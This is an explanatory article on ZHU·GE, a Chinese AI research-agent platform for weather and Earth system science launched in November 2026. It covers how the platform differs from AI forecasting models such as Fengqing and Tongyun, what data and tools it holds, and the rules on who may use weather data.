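# ZHU·GE: China's AI Research Platform for Weather and Earth System Science

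## What is ZHU·GE, and what was launched in November 2026?

ZHU·GE is an artificial intelligence (AI) platform for research on weather, climate and the rest of the Earth system. The China Meteorological Administration (CMA), which is China's national weather service, and the state-backed research institute Shanghai AI Laboratory launched it on 23 November 2026. A researcher types in a goal in ordinary language. The platform then searches for relevant papers and data, plans a study, writes and runs the code, analyzes the results and revises the plan accordingly. It is meant to produce research findings, unlike a weather model, which produces forecasts.

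### The launch

The two organizations presented ZHU·GE at the 2026 Xiong'an International Symposium on Meteorological Artificial Intelligence (the English name used in CGTN's *China launches AI platform for Earth system research*, 2026). Xiong'an is a new city under construction in Hebei province, south of Beijing, and the CMA has made it a base for AI work. The CMA, the provincial government and the committee that runs the city set up a research institute there for AI in meteorology. The institute showed a forecasting model, Tongyun, at the same symposium, according to *雄安日记* by the Xinhua reporter 曲 (2026). On the day of the ZHU·GE launch, the CMA's head, Chen Zhenlin, held talks in Xiong'an with Florian Pappenberger, the director of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The subjects included high-performance computing and AI-based prediction, according to 第一财经's *中国气象局与欧洲中期天气预报中心召开双边会议*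 (2026).

*Tech fuels global weather governance* (Zhao, 2025) reported that Pakistan, Ethiopia, the Solomon Islands, Mongolia and Djibouti had adopted the CMA's early-warning system. Shanghai AI Laboratory develops language models and applies AI to the sciences.

The two jointly led the development of ZHU·GE, according to China Science Daily reporter 高 (2026) in *地球系统智能科研平台“ZHU·GE（诸葛）”推出*. They built on Tianqing, a CMA data platform, and Duanyan·Lingtai, an existing research agent. They concentrated on connecting large volumes of weather data and atmospheric knowledge to these systems, reworking the research framework, and running trials in particular settings. ZHU·GE therefore looks like an adaptation of an existing agent to one field of science, and a good part of its ability presumably comes from that agent.

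The main Chinese reports of the launch are nearly word-for-word identical. IT之家's *我国研发的地球系统智能科研平台“ZHU·GE”推出* (2026) credits the text to the CMA's newspaper, China Meteorological News. 第一财经's *地球系统智能科研平台“ZHU·GE”推出* (2026) credits it to the state broadcaster CCTV, whose reporter got the information from the CMA. These reports repeat the developers' own description of their product, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

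### The name

ZHU·GE stands for Zone-to-global Holistic Understanding by Generative Earth-system modeling. The developers explain the phrase as a movement from the local to the global, and from observed facts to scientific understanding. The letters also spell the Chinese surname Zhuge (诸葛), which 高 printed in characters beside the acronym. Many Chinese readers will think of Zhuge Liang, a third-century statesman whom the novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* portrays as a strategist who could foresee fog and wind.

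The developers describe ZHU·GE as an assistant that carries out studies and can use models as one of several resources. The English phrase "generative Earth-system modeling" could mislead because it sounds like a program that simulates the planet.

### Language models, tools and agents

A language model is an AI model that learns from very large amounts of text and can read, write, reason and produce computer code. On its own it can write a program to average fifty years of rainfall, but it cannot open the rainfall archive or run the program. For that it needs tools, which are programs or data services it can call, such as a plotting routine or a database query. The model writes a request, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result for the model to read.

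A research agent consists of one or more language models running in a loop with such tools to carry out a research task in many steps. After each result, the model chooses the next step, such as fetching another dataset, correcting the code or trying a different comparison. Some systems divide the work among several agents. *AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化* (张, 2026), in Science and Technology Daily, describes how such a system starts several agents at once to search the literature from different angles, analyze the evidence and compare rival explanations, then brings their lines of inquiry together.

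### The Earth system and its models

The Earth system consists of the interacting atmosphere, oceans, land, ice and living things. Mountain floods and debris flows show why researchers want to study these parts together. At a Chinese Academy of Sciences forum in October 2026, the disaster researcher Cui Peng explained that the same rainfall can have completely different consequences depending on the terrain, the geology and the water already in the soil. A rainfall forecast covers only the first step in such a disaster. Cui's team follows the whole process, from rain soaking into the ground to the slope giving way and the debris moving downhill, and has brought the warning time to about two hours.

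孙 (2026), in *AI要读懂地球，不能只靠数据*, reported this and a more general worry from the same forum. Li Xin, of the academy's Institute of Tibetan Plateau Research, compared the Earth system with Go, a board game with completely transparent rules at which AI beat the best human players. The Earth system's rules are not completely transparent, and no finite set of training data can cover everything that might happen in it. Liu Yansui of Henan University argued that people belong inside the system as one of its variables. The discussion bears directly on ZHU·GE, whose developers stress its petabytes of data, because more data does not automatically bring deeper understanding.

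Researchers have long studied this system with numerical models, which are programs that simulate the atmosphere or climate by solving physical equations. A model starts from the state of the air or sea at one moment, computes the state a short time later, and repeats this until it has covered the days or centuries of interest.

These programs are very large. CAS-ESM2.0, a Chinese model of the whole Earth system, has about 4 million lines of code, according to 中国科学院大气物理研究所's *地球系统数值模拟装置* (2024). Its eight main component models cover the circulation of the atmosphere and of the ocean, sea ice, land surface processes, vegetation, airborne particles and atmospheric chemistry, and the biochemistry of land and sea. At their finest resolution, the atmospheric model has a horizontal grid spacing of 24 kilometers and 69 vertical layers, and the ocean model has a spacing of 7.8 kilometers and 55 layers.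 CAS-ESM2.0 belongs to EarthLab, a national facility in Beijing's Miyun District. EarthLab can also couple regional and global simulations so that each influences the other, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Earth System Numerical Simulation Facility* (2025).

*Climate in a Bottle* (2025), a paper on using generative AI to represent the global atmosphere at kilometer scale, explains that physical climate models produce masses of output, which users must search for what they care about, such as rare extreme weather in one region. That search takes a lot of code and patience, so it is an obvious task for a research agent.

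### From a goal to a finding

In the reported workflow, a person first states a research goal in ordinary language. Suppose, for example, that a climate scientist asks whether a warm Indian Ocean in spring makes the following summer wetter along the Yangtze River.

The platform first identifies and retrieves the literature, data and models relevant to the goal. Here that would mean earlier papers on the subject, decades of sea temperatures and rain gauge records. Next it plans the research, deciding which years to compare, which stretch of river to include, and how to separate the Indian Ocean's influence from that of El Niño, the recurring warming of the tropical Pacific. It then writes the necessary programs, runs the experiment and analyzes the results.

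Then it uses the feedback to redirect the research. If the link between ocean and rain vanished in the second half of the record, an agent might check whether the climate had changed or only the measuring instruments. This last step separates an agent from an ordinary script, which runs the same operations whatever the results are.

In the launch text, the developers do not specify what they mean by "experiment." In climate science, the word can mean a statistical test on past records, which may take minutes on a laptop, or a pair of simulations with a numerical model, one with the warm ocean and one without, which may take days on a supercomputer. The simulations give much better evidence about causes. The developers also describe every step after the opening request as autonomous, but they do not explain when a researcher can inspect the plan or overrule it, which a scientist who has to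 defend the finding would want to know.

The CMA and the laboratory list four uses for the platform:

- studying mechanisms, that is, working out why a pattern of weather or climate arises
- developing methods of prediction
- building scientific models
- improving models that already exist

The Yangtze question falls under the first. If the answer is yes, a forecaster could build spring ocean temperatures into a seasonal outlook, and the study would have moved on to the second. The developers state that ZHU·GE should help with this kind of step, turning scientific knowledge into operational capability, meaning the CMA's daily forecasts and warnings. "Model" in the last two uses could refer to a numerical model, a statistical formula or an AI forecasting model, so ZHU·GE might help build a forecasting model without being one itself.

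### The delay that ZHU·GE should shorten

ZHU·GE's main promise is faster research. The Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) report *AI助手缩短科研“验证路”* (2026) opens with the time it takes to get from a scientific question to a verified answer. Researchers have to look up literature, collect data, write programs, design experiments and analyze results, which often takes months or longer. These five tasks match the platform's workflow almost exactly. The developers are trying to speed up all of them, whereas a literature search engine or a coding assistant would help with only one.

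Estimates of how much time an agent could save have to come from AI in other fields. *从“工具”到“搭档” AI应怎样助力科研* (2026), a report by the news agency Xinhua (新华社), estimates that AI cuts a literature review from half a year of reading to a few hours, and calculations from days or weeks to a few seconds. These are round figures meant to illustrate a trend, and they don't come from a particular study.

张 recounts a case from 2025 in which biologists at Imperial College London asked Google's "co-scientist" system how bacteria of different species exchange DNA, a problem they were studying. They withheld their own unpublished results and let it use only public literature and data. After about two days it produced an explanation that largely agreed with the one they had reached through years of experiments. One of the biologists, Tiago Costa, compared the gain to starting a 100-meter race at the 30-meter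 mark. The system had supplied a hypothesis, which the team had reason to believe because of their experiments.

The optics researcher Luo Xiangang makes a similar distinction in a Guangming Daily discussion, 焦 (2026), in *结果“一键输出”，科研过程还重要吗*. Luo's team began studying unusual optical effects at the nanometer scale in 2003, when it could run only a few physical experiments a week, and Luo thinks AI would have shortened the decade of failed calculations that followed. AI can now do months of simulation in hours, but it needs a clearly defined objective, and in Luo's view choosing that objective is the most important step in research. The same applies to weather forecasting. An agent told to minimize the average error of a rainfall forecast may choose a method that predicts drizzle well but misses the rare storm that floods a city.

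Some of the delay has nothing to do with labor, so an agent will not remove it. In materials science, 新华社 reports, Google DeepMind's AI tools predicted 2.2 million new crystals, 380,000 of them stable, but laboratories have confirmed fewer than 0.2% of the predictions. Faster prediction shifted the bottleneck to laboratory testing. In meteorology, testing a claim about a rare kind of storm may require waiting for more such storms, and a long climate simulation takes the same time to run whether an agent or a student wrote the code. ZHU·GE should therefore help most with questions that existing records can answer.

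### What the launch reports leave out

The developers' launch text does not name the language model ZHU·GE uses or give any test scores or user numbers for the platform. The CMA has its own language model, Fenghe, which it released as open source in July 2026. Fenghe gives users weather information, service recommendations and risk alerts, according to Xinhua's *China launches global open-source initiative for AI weather model* (2026). The launch text does not link Fenghe to ZHU·GE, and a model that gives good weather advice would not necessarily be able to plan studies and write research code.

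The missing test scores are the most serious of these gaps. The developers state that ZHU·GE can quickly turn a research idea into conclusions that are backed by large amounts of data and that other scientists can verify. The launch text does not include even one completed study with open code and data, which would let outsiders begin to judge that claim.

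## How does it differ from AI models that forecast the weather?

Developers train AI forecasting models on past weather data to predict future weather directly. These models are easier to judge than ZHU·GE because anyone can compare their forecasts with the weather that followed. The CMA has several such models, and the newest, Tongyun, appeared at the same symposium as ZHU·GE, so the two kinds of system are easy to confuse.

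### How an AI forecasting model works

The model starts from a description of the atmosphere at one moment: temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at many heights above every point of a global grid. Fengqing, the CMA's model for the next 15 days, has a grid point every 0.25 degrees, which makes about a million points. From these numbers the model calculates the same set of numbers for a few hours later. If X(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t and the step is six hours, the model is a function f such that

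X(t + 6 hours) ≈ f(X(t))

Programmers write out the physical equations in a numerical model, whereas developers produce f by training a neural network, which has millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. They give the network the weather at many past moments, and a training program compares each output with the weather six hours later and adjusts the weights to reduce the average error. Many developers take the past weather from ERA5, a reconstruction that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by combining old observations with a numerical model.

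To forecast further ahead, the model uses its own output as the next input. A ten-day forecast takes 40 six-hour steps, and only the first starts from an estimate of the real weather, so errors build up. In *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators*, Pantiukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) measured this in Pangu-Weather, which they ran in 24-hour steps. Its global temperature near the ground drifted colder by 0.034 °C per day. The model cooled more when it started from its own forecast than when it started from ERA5 data for the same time. Its forecasts had lost some fine detail by then, and smoothing the ERA5 data in a similar way reproduced most of the extra cooling.

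Training itself can cause this loss of detail. Suppose a typhoon is equally likely to hit or miss a town, with winds of 50 meters per second if it hits and 10 if it misses. A model trained to minimize the squared error does best by forecasting the average, 30, which the town will get in neither case. Developers can reduce the problem by having a model produce many different forecasts, called an ensemble, instead of one average. *AI for atmosphere–ocean sciences* (Luo, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how they can also limit the build-up of errors by running several steps in a row during training and counting the error at each. The developers of FuXi-S2S, a longer-range model, gradually extended these training runs from 1 day to 17. The model makes useful forecasts of daily averages up to 42 days ahead.

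### What a research agent produces

Fengqing takes in the current state of the atmosphere and forecasts the weather, such as next Tuesday's rain. It has no input for a question like the one about the Indian Ocean and the Yangtze. A research agent takes in the question and may not need current weather data. Its output could be an analysis of fifty summers, a program that other researchers can run, or a conclusion about whether the ocean matters.

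Success is also measured differently. Developers can test a forecasting model every day against observations from thousands of weather stations and summarize the results in a few error scores. Next week's observations won't settle a conclusion about the Yangtze, so another scientist has to check whether the data suit the question, whether the code does what the agent reports, and whether the result supports the conclusion. This takes much longer, and two competent reviewers may disagree.

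A forecasting model can also produce a correct forecast without an explanation. It may have learned the link between a warm ocean and a wet summer from its training data, but a climate scientist can't simply read that link from its weights. *TianJi* (2026), a paper from the developers of a Chinese research agent, makes much the same contrast and calls AI forecasting "essentially statistical fitting."

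The distinction is less clear when an agent builds or improves a forecasting model, which is one of ZHU·GE's stated uses. The resulting model is then scored on its forecasts like any other.

### The CMA's own models

Most of the CMA's forecasting models have names beginning with *feng*, the Chinese word for wind. Fengqing, which the CMA developed with Tsinghua University in 2024, forecasts up to 15 days ahead in six-hour steps. Its training penalizes violations of energy conservation as well as forecast errors. The CMA has released the model and the code that runs it. An upgrade in December 2025 added 11 variables, including precipitation and solar radiation, according to CGTN (2025). At the same time, the CMA upgraded Fenglei, which forecasts the next few hours, to predict the amount of rain directly instead of predicting radar echoes.

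*Preliminary Evaluation the Operational Application Effect of "Fengqing"* (Li, Gong and Cao, 2026) compares Fengqing with ECMWF's numerical model on the weather of 2024 in and around China. Fengqing's temperature errors were up to 37.66% lower, and its threat score for heavy rain three to seven days ahead was up to 43.53% higher. The threat score is the number of correctly forecast events (hits) divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms, so false alarms lower it. These percentages are relative. For example, a rise from 0.100 to 0.144 would be a 44% improvement but would still leave far more misses and false alarms than hits. Fengqing was slightly better at predicting where typhoons would go but systematically underestimated their strength. The averaging described above would be expected to cause such underestimates, but the evaluation does not establish the cause. Li, Gong and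 Cao all work at the CMA's National Meteorological Centre, so the results still need an outside check.

Fengshun covers the subseasonal to seasonal range, roughly two weeks to several months ahead. Its design follows that of FuXi-S2S, according to its developers' answers in ECMWF's *CMAandFDU*, a team page from the AI Weather Quest forecasting contest. Fengshun takes the weather of the two preceding days as input and forecasts one day at a time. At each step it can add random variations, which follow a learned pattern, to its internal description of the atmosphere. Repeating this produces an ensemble of possible futures, which matters at this range because nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day a month ahead. The developers say the output looks too smooth.

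The models described so far start from a complete grid that others have built from scattered measurements. Fengyuan is meant to generate global forecasts directly from observations, according to its chief scientist, Wang Yaqiang, quoted in *China unveils a new AI meteorological model* (Zhao, 2025). One part estimates the present state of the atmosphere from the observations, and another predicts how that state will change. The CMA released Fengyuan as an open platform for research, and Wang expects it to support daily forecasting only after further tests.

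Tongyun is a base model for the rest of the family. Until now, each model has had to learn the atmosphere's behavior separately. Tongyun learns how the weather evolves over periods from three hours to 15 days or longer, and each *feng* model draws on this for its own range. Tongyun's chief architect, Dou Zesheng, told 曲 that sharing a base model makes the others cheaper to run and quicker to improve. Developers have used Tongyun to improve Fengshun since March 2026. They presented it together with a framework called XMetAI, which 曲 mentions only by name. It is probably the software they use to build, train and run the models, since that is what "framework" usually means in AI development.

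Unlike the other models in the CMA's family, Fenghe is a language model. *Fenghe goes open-source as Global Initiative kicks off* (CMA, 2026) gives its size as on the order of a hundred billion parameters (weights) and its training text as 50 million tokens (pieces of words) of material from weather services. *China unveils weather model powered by AI* (Zhao, 2025) gives a figure of 550 billion tokens of meteorological data, so different that the two figures probably count different things. Zhao also describes a platform for building agents that connects Fenghe to Fengqing and Fenglei. A driver planning a weekend trip could use it to get a forecast from Fengqing and advice from Fenghe on which flooded highway to avoid. Fenghe is closer to ZHU·GE than the other models are, since both involve language and tools, but it offers people practical advice, while ZHU·GE is meant to produce new findings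 about the atmosphere.

### How the two could work together

This example and its numbers are invented. Suppose a forecaster suspects that an AI model's forecasts are too cold for winter nights in the Sichuan Basin, and asks a research agent to investigate. The agent collects the model's five-day forecasts for 13 winters and compares them with thermometer readings. In the first ten winters, the forecasts are 1.8 °C too cold on average. The agent finds no such error on summer nights.

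The agent then writes a correction. The simplest kind subtracts the average past error from each new forecast:

corrected forecast = forecast − average of (past forecast − past observation)

Here the average past error is −1.8 °C, so the correction adds 1.8 °C to the forecast for every winter night. Forecasters have long used this method. For forecasts weeks or months ahead, *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) describes a version that runs the model for the same calendar day in each of the past 20 years and subtracts the average error from the new forecast.

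The agent now tests the correction on the last three winters, which it has not used until this point. The test would mean little if the agent had tried fifty corrections on those winters and kept the best. If the forecasts scatter by 2 °C around their average error of 1.8 °C, the typical error before correction is √(1.8² + 2²), or about 2.7 °C. If an average error of 0.3 °C remains after correction, because the test winters were not quite like the earlier ones, the typical error falls to √(0.3² + 2²), or about 2.0 °C. The correction has then removed most of the constant error and none of the scatter. The agent passes the code and results to the forecasters, who run the corrected and uncorrected forecasts side by side for a winter before deciding whether to use the correction.

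Pantiukhin and colleagues at Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute have done something similar. Under human supervision, language-model agents ran tests, recorded their predictions beforehand and checked one another's work. The agents changed 6,144 of Pangu-Weather's 64.2 million weights to reduce its cold drift. On dates within the training period, the average error after 60 days shrank from −2.09 °C to −0.78 °C. On dates from 2020 to 2023, outside that period, the edit cut the ten-day drift by about 27%. But adding a fixed amount of warming after every forecast step, without changing the weights, worked as well or better, which the agents would have missed if they had compared their edit only with the original model.

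Pantiukhin and colleagues also tried to improve ten-day forecasts in seven AI weather models. They had decided in advance that an edit must lower the average error by at least 1% without raising the error of any checked variable by more than 0.5%. No edit passed. Of the two edits they single out, the one to Aurora, a large Microsoft model, came closer, reducing the error by 0.79%. In a climate model called DLESyM, an edit to the ocean part cut the global temperature error by 35–38% but made the summer air over the Sahel, the belt of land south of the Sahara, drier and less like ERA5, a problem that someone looking only at the global score would have missed.

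### From a better score to a daily forecast

A forecasting service can't start its model from ERA5 because the data arrive too late. The preliminary version comes out about five days late and the final version two to three months late, according to *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026). The service has to start from another estimate of the atmosphere, and small differences between that estimate and ERA5 can grow with every forecast step.

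Fengshun's developers reported to ECMWF that during the AI Weather Quest their ERA5 data came six days late and that the live performance of one version, FengshunAdjust, suffered. The contest's first target is days 19 to 25. With data six days old, a model has to forecast days 25 to 31 from its starting point, so a test on past data that ignored the delay would have been easier.

The choice of test can also make a model look better than it is. According to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), an AI model trained on ERA5 has an unfair advantage over a numerical model if testers check both against ERA5, or if they score both by the error measure that the AI model was trained to minimize. Testing against rain gauge and thermometer readings is fairer. *WP-MIP* (2026), a comparison of AI and numerical models, treats good standard scores as necessary but not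 sufficient.

In *Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026) prepared Aurora on data from 1959 to 1968 and tested it on the following 54 years in chronological order. The unchanged model tended to make larger errors when temperatures were further from those of the first decade. The researchers got better results by continually updating two corrections, one for errors that persist in a region and one for errors that vary with the day's winds, using only observations that would have been available at the time. The fixed correction in the Sichuan example does not account for a changing climate or for errors that depend on the wind.

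Upgrades to numerical models cause a similar problem, because many AI models start from those models' estimates of the atmosphere. Google trained its forecasting model *WeatherNext 3* (2026) on data up to 30 June 2026 to include a recent ECMWF upgrade, then tested it on live data feeds for the next six weeks. It beat ECMWF's AI ensemble by about 10% on upper-air variables in the first forecast week. This is better evidence of usefulness than a score on old data, but the developers warn against reading too much into six weeks. A test in July and August also can't show how well the model forecasts a northern winter. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) argues that live testing should be the main standard of readiness and should continue after a model enters service.

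The CMA is trying to organize this move from research to daily use. In April 2026 it launched a second demonstration program for AI forecasting models, with a common evaluation system, according to WMO's *The 2nd AI Meteorological Forecasting Model Demonstration Program of CMA launched* (2026). The program covers forecasts for 0–3 hours, 0–15 days and 15–60 days ahead, and for the first time it assesses ensembles and how well models represent uncertainty. The teams run their models on data sent by the organizers, who then collect and check the forecasts. 赵 (2026), in *“精”益求精！第二届AI气象预报模型示范计划在雄安启动*, lists weak results in operational use among the problems that led to the program.

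A correction written by an agent would need the same kind of trial, and someone would have to maintain it. If developers retrained the forecasting model and removed its cold error, the old correction would make every winter night's forecast for the Sichuan Basin 1.8 °C too warm.

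## What data and tools does it have, and who may use them?

The developers gave five figures for ZHU·GE's holdings at launch, which 高 reported:

- about 10 petabytes of public scientific data
- a first petabyte of data that the CMA has authorized for the platform
- about 2 million literature records
- more than 5,000 code tools
- more than 10 general research skills

The platform's 11 petabytes of data would fill about 11,000 laptops with one-terabyte disks, and the CMA is still connecting more of its own data. The launch text does not list the datasets, and they might not include the specific rain gauge records a researcher needs.

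### Records, tools and skills

A literature record normally gives a publication's title, authors, journal and date, and often its abstract, but it need not include the full text. With records alone, an agent studying the Indian Ocean and the Yangtze could quickly find the relevant papers, but it might not learn which years each study used or how the researchers separated out the effects of El Niño, because abstracts often omit such details. Abstracts also tend to leave out limitations, so an agent that read nothing else would probably treat the question as more settled than it is. At 3 kilobytes each, 2 million records take up only 6 gigabytes. The developers do not state how many full texts the platform has.

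A code tool saves the agent from writing its own program. For example, a global average temperature must be weighted by area, because on a latitude-longitude grid the cells at 60° north have half the area of those at the equator. Without weighting, the small, cold cells count too much. A tested tool includes this correction, which a language model might omit when writing new code.

Having 5,000 tools makes it harder for the agent to find the right one. If each description took 200 tokens, the full list would be a million tokens, too much to reread at every step. An agent with this many tools would probably search the list and read only a few descriptions, whatever protocol it uses.

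"Skill" has a less settled meaning, but developers of agents generally use it for a set of written instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with sample programs. Following a skill for testing a statistical link, an agent might write down its hypothesis first, set aside some years of data for a final test, and check whether two or three extreme summers account for the whole result. The agent would still call tools to do the arithmetic. ZHU·GE's developers call its skills "general," so the skills probably cover work common to many sciences, such as reviewing literature, rather than specialized tasks such as analyzing typhoons.

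### Observations, reanalysis and simulations

Climate researchers work with three main kinds of data. An agent that confuses them can get a wrong answer from correct code.

Observations are measurements by instruments such as thermometers, rain gauges, balloons, radars and satellites. China's network has 10 Fengyun satellites, 842 weather radars and more than 100,000 ground stations, according to Huanqiu's *这两个天气预报数据里,有岁月静好的“密码”* (2026). The automatic stations are 9.8 kilometers apart on average, which is dense for a country of China's size, but a thunderstorm a few kilometers wide can still pass between two of them.

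Long records can also show false changes in climate, because weather services move stations and replace instruments, and cities grow around thermometers that once stood in fields. If a service moved a thermometer from a town center to a cooler airfield in 1985, the record would show a sudden cooling that never happened. Many other records are short. The CMA (2025) lists a global surface dataset that goes back to 1850, but its balloon dataset starts in 1979 and its Fengyun ocean dataset in 2009. An agent that used only the Fengyun data for the Yangtze question would have at most 18 springs to compare, and El Niño affected several of them.

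A reanalysis, such as ERA5, uses a numerical model to fill the gaps between past observations. Google, in its catalog of environmental datasets, describes the result as globally complete and consistent. To make one, a weather center runs the model forward a few hours, compares this short forecast with the observations from that time, and moves the forecast toward them. For a single temperature, the simplest version is

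corrected value = forecast + K × (observation − forecast)

K is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how much the center trusts each source. If the forecast typically errs by 1 °C and the thermometer by 0.5 °C, and the two errors are unrelated, the best choice is K = 1² / (1² + 0.5²) = 0.8. A forecast of 20 °C and a reading of 22 °C then give a corrected value of 21.6 °C. The model starts its next short forecast from the corrected values, and the center repeats this through decades of records. Real systems adjust millions of values together, so a reading in one place also corrects the forecast nearby.

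Far from any observation, nothing corrects the forecast, so the reanalysis mostly contains the model's own estimate. Rainfall in ERA5 and many other reanalyses comes largely from the model even where gauges exist, so an agent could "discover" a link between the ocean and rain that the model's programmers had built in. A reanalysis can also show false trends, because it may become wetter or warmer when a new satellite starts sending data, although the climate did not change. The CMA's own reanalysis starts in 1979 and has grid spacings of 10 and 25 kilometers. For the Yangtze question, it covers 47 full years up to 2025, but an agent should still check it against rain gauges.

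Simulation output comes from a numerical model that runs without such corrections. It can cover conditions that nobody has measured, such as the climate of 2090 or a world with a cooler Indian Ocean, but it also contains the model's errors. If a climate model simulates the ocean as well, its weather for 1998 is unrelated to the actual weather of that year, when the Yangtze flooded disastrously. Researchers can still compare simulated and real averages and flood frequencies over many years. An agent that matched the simulation with real floods year by year would find no connection and might wrongly conclude that the ocean has no effect on flooding.

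The developers do not say how the 11 petabytes divide among these kinds of data, but most of the volume is probably satellite, radar, reanalysis or simulation data. If 100,000 stations each recorded ten quantities every hour, at 4 bytes per number, they would produce about 35 gigabytes a year. Fifty years of this would come to less than 2 terabytes, or under 0.02% of the total. A reanalysis with a million grid points, 37 levels and ten variables would produce about 1.5 gigabytes for every hour of weather, or about 0.6 petabytes over 47 years. Despite their small volume, the station readings may be the best evidence for a question about rain on the ground.

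### Working with petabytes

Reading one petabyte at 1 gigabyte a second takes about 11.6 days, so reading all 11 petabytes would take about four months. A large data center can read from many disks at once, but it can't give its full capacity to every researcher's question.

The agent therefore has to choose which data to read, and that takes some understanding of the weather. For the Yangtze question, one monthly map of sea temperature on a million-point grid takes up about 4 megabytes. The maps for 47 years come to 2.3 gigabytes, which the agent could read in a little over two seconds. Hourly maps for the same years would take about 27 minutes, and the whole reanalysis, with all its levels and variables, would take a week. Monthly averages are fine for the ocean, which warms and cools slowly, but they can hide bursts of heavy rain, and one three-day storm may bring much of a summer's total.

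It also helps to run the program where the data are stored and send back only the result. *基于天擎的天气雷达基数据显示分析系统* (2024) describes how engineers in the northwestern province of Gansu did this with weather radar. Their radar files had long been stored offline in complicated formats. The engineers moved them into a cloud archive on Tianqing, the CMA data platform that ZHU·GE also uses, and put the software for reading and displaying them in the same place. Forecasters can now search for a past storm and view its radar images in a browser, which uses much less network capacity than downloading the files.

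ZHU·GE could work the same way with the CMA's petabyte of data. The developers have not said where they keep the 10 petabytes of public data. If some of it is in other data centers, the agent would have to send its programs there or copy the data it needs.

### Tianqing and the newer Earth system platform

Tianqing collects data from across the weather service, stores them and supplies them to other programs. Before Tianqing, the CMA had many separate systems. *全国综合气象信息共享平台建设* (2018), a paper on an earlier attempt to unify them, reports that the National Meteorological Information Center built a central database in 2006 but did not extend it to the provinces. The satellite center and the main forecasting programs kept their own data stores, and most provinces built their own small databases. The national center was by then receiving about 1 terabyte of data a day, in 14 categories, and its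 archive had reached petabytes. At that rate, a petabyte arrives in less than three years, so ZHU·GE's first authorized petabyte can be only part of what the CMA holds.

Programs get data from such a platform through software interfaces. *基于大数据云平台的天山气象APP设计与应用* (陶, 侯 and colleagues, 2024) describes a weather app for Xinjiang, in China's far west, that gets station readings, gridded maps of current weather, radar images and warnings from a big data cloud platform. The app responds within milliseconds, but its speed is a poor guide to how the platform would serve ZHU·GE, because a research agent may request fifty years of data from thousands of places, while an app user typically wants the current weather at one place.

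*An Earth-System Data Platform Oriented to Meteorological Applications*, by 肖, 杨 and colleagues, reports bottlenecks in how existing cloud platforms exchange, process, store and serve data, and in their support for AI. It proposes CMAEDaaS as a successor to the CMA's older design. "DaaS" usually stands for "data as a service," and the added E presumably for "Earth." The design brings in data from the whole Earth system and has new methods for storing and sharing very large volumes. It also breaks the weather service's software into components that run in the cloud, so several applications could use the same program for processing radar data, for instance. 肖 and colleagues deployed the platform and found its processing and response speeds good enough for the weather service's needs. Most of them work at the National Meteorological Information Center, so this is an in-house assessment.

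The launch reports differ on which platform ZHU·GE uses. 高 calls it the "Earth system data platform · Tianqing," while 第一财经, in an otherwise identical sentence, calls it the "meteorological big data cloud platform · Tianqing." The second name is older. The Gansu radar paper uses Tianqing, which it translates as CMADaaS, for the province's meteorological big data cloud platform. The first name closely matches the Chinese name of CMAEDaaS.

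Both reports therefore almost certainly refer to the same system, which the CMA is turning from a weather data platform into an Earth system one, though neither report states this. It is less clear how far the change had gone by the launch. In June 2026, Shen Lifeng, a deputy director of the CMA's data department, still described the Earth system platform as under construction, according to *中国气象局：正积极推进地球系统数据国际交换中心建设* (周, 2026). The change matters for ZHU·GE because AI support was one of the older design's weak points.

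### Who may use it

The developers plan to extend ZHU·GE first to all of the CMA's research and operational units, then to members of a national alliance that links meteorological research with education (全国气象科教融合创新联盟). Universities and research institutes in the alliance will be able to use it through a "research token" service. The developers also plan to explore an international service. They gave no dates for these steps, and the launch reports do not list the alliance's members or mention a way for universities outside it to get access.

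The developers have not explained what a research token covers. AI companies usually charge for language models by the token, so the service is probably metered, with each institution receiving or buying an allowance. Agents can use up tokens quickly. If a study takes 50 steps, each step adds 2,000 tokens of code and results, and the model rereads everything so far each time, the model processes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) tokens, or about 2.6 million, although the study is only 100,000 tokens long. Developers can reduce this processing by storing or summarizing earlier steps.

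Tokens are also a poor measure of computing, because an agent can start a month-long climate simulation with a request of a few hundred tokens. If research tokens cover only the language model, a university would need its own supercomputer time for such experiments, and a small department might only be able to study existing data.

### Rules on sharing weather data

Foreign researchers can probably get much of the 10 petabytes of public data elsewhere. The CMA's own data are harder to obtain. 赵 lists difficulty getting core weather data, even within China, as one obstacle to building AI forecasting models.

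China has long encouraged data sharing. The science ministry and the CMA began a pilot project in 2001 that led to the National Meteorological Science Data Center (罗, 陈 and colleagues, 2024, *多类型气象科学数据在线汇交和共享平台建设与管理*). National rules now require researchers to submit their scientific data to such centers. The CMA (2026) says it opened 106 types of data and products to the public in six batches, starting in 2001. WMO's *The 7th Catalogue of Global Open Data unveiled* (2026) reports 16 more types in April 2026. Most of the examples it names are forecasts, which are less useful than long series of measurements for studying how the climate works.

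China's Data Security Law of 2021, however, sets up a system for classifying data by importance and restricts the export of important data. In 2026 the CMA issued trial rules that let it authorize others to operate and develop public weather data. Shen said in June that weather data affect national security, and the CMA wants to be able to trace and audit their use and hold users responsible.

In October 2026 the CMA opened a "trusted data space" meant to satisfy both aims. Users can run calculations on the data inside it and take out the results, but not the raw data. According to 第一财经's *中国气象局发布两项重大成果* (2026), its first list has 33 kinds of frequent, detailed data, more than 85% of which the CMA had never offered to the public before. Each dataset has an identifier that lets the CMA track it from registration to final use. Permissions are based on the Earth system data platform and depend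 on the data's type and sensitivity.

No launch report connects ZHU·GE to this data space, but an agent would suit it because it could work inside the space and return only charts and conclusions. Those conclusions would be harder to check, because a scientist without permission to use the same data could read the agent's code but not run it on the data.

International rules would not require China to share most of these data either. In 2021 the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, adopted its Unified Data Policy, which requires members to exchange "core" data free of charge and without conditions on use. It also asks them to exchange "recommended" data, on which they may set conditions. Core data include readings from a basic global network, in which ground stations should be no more than about 200 kilometers apart. China needs roughly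 240 stations to meet that standard and has more than 100,000. A foreign scientist studying a flood in one river valley would need data from the denser network, which the basic requirement does not cover.

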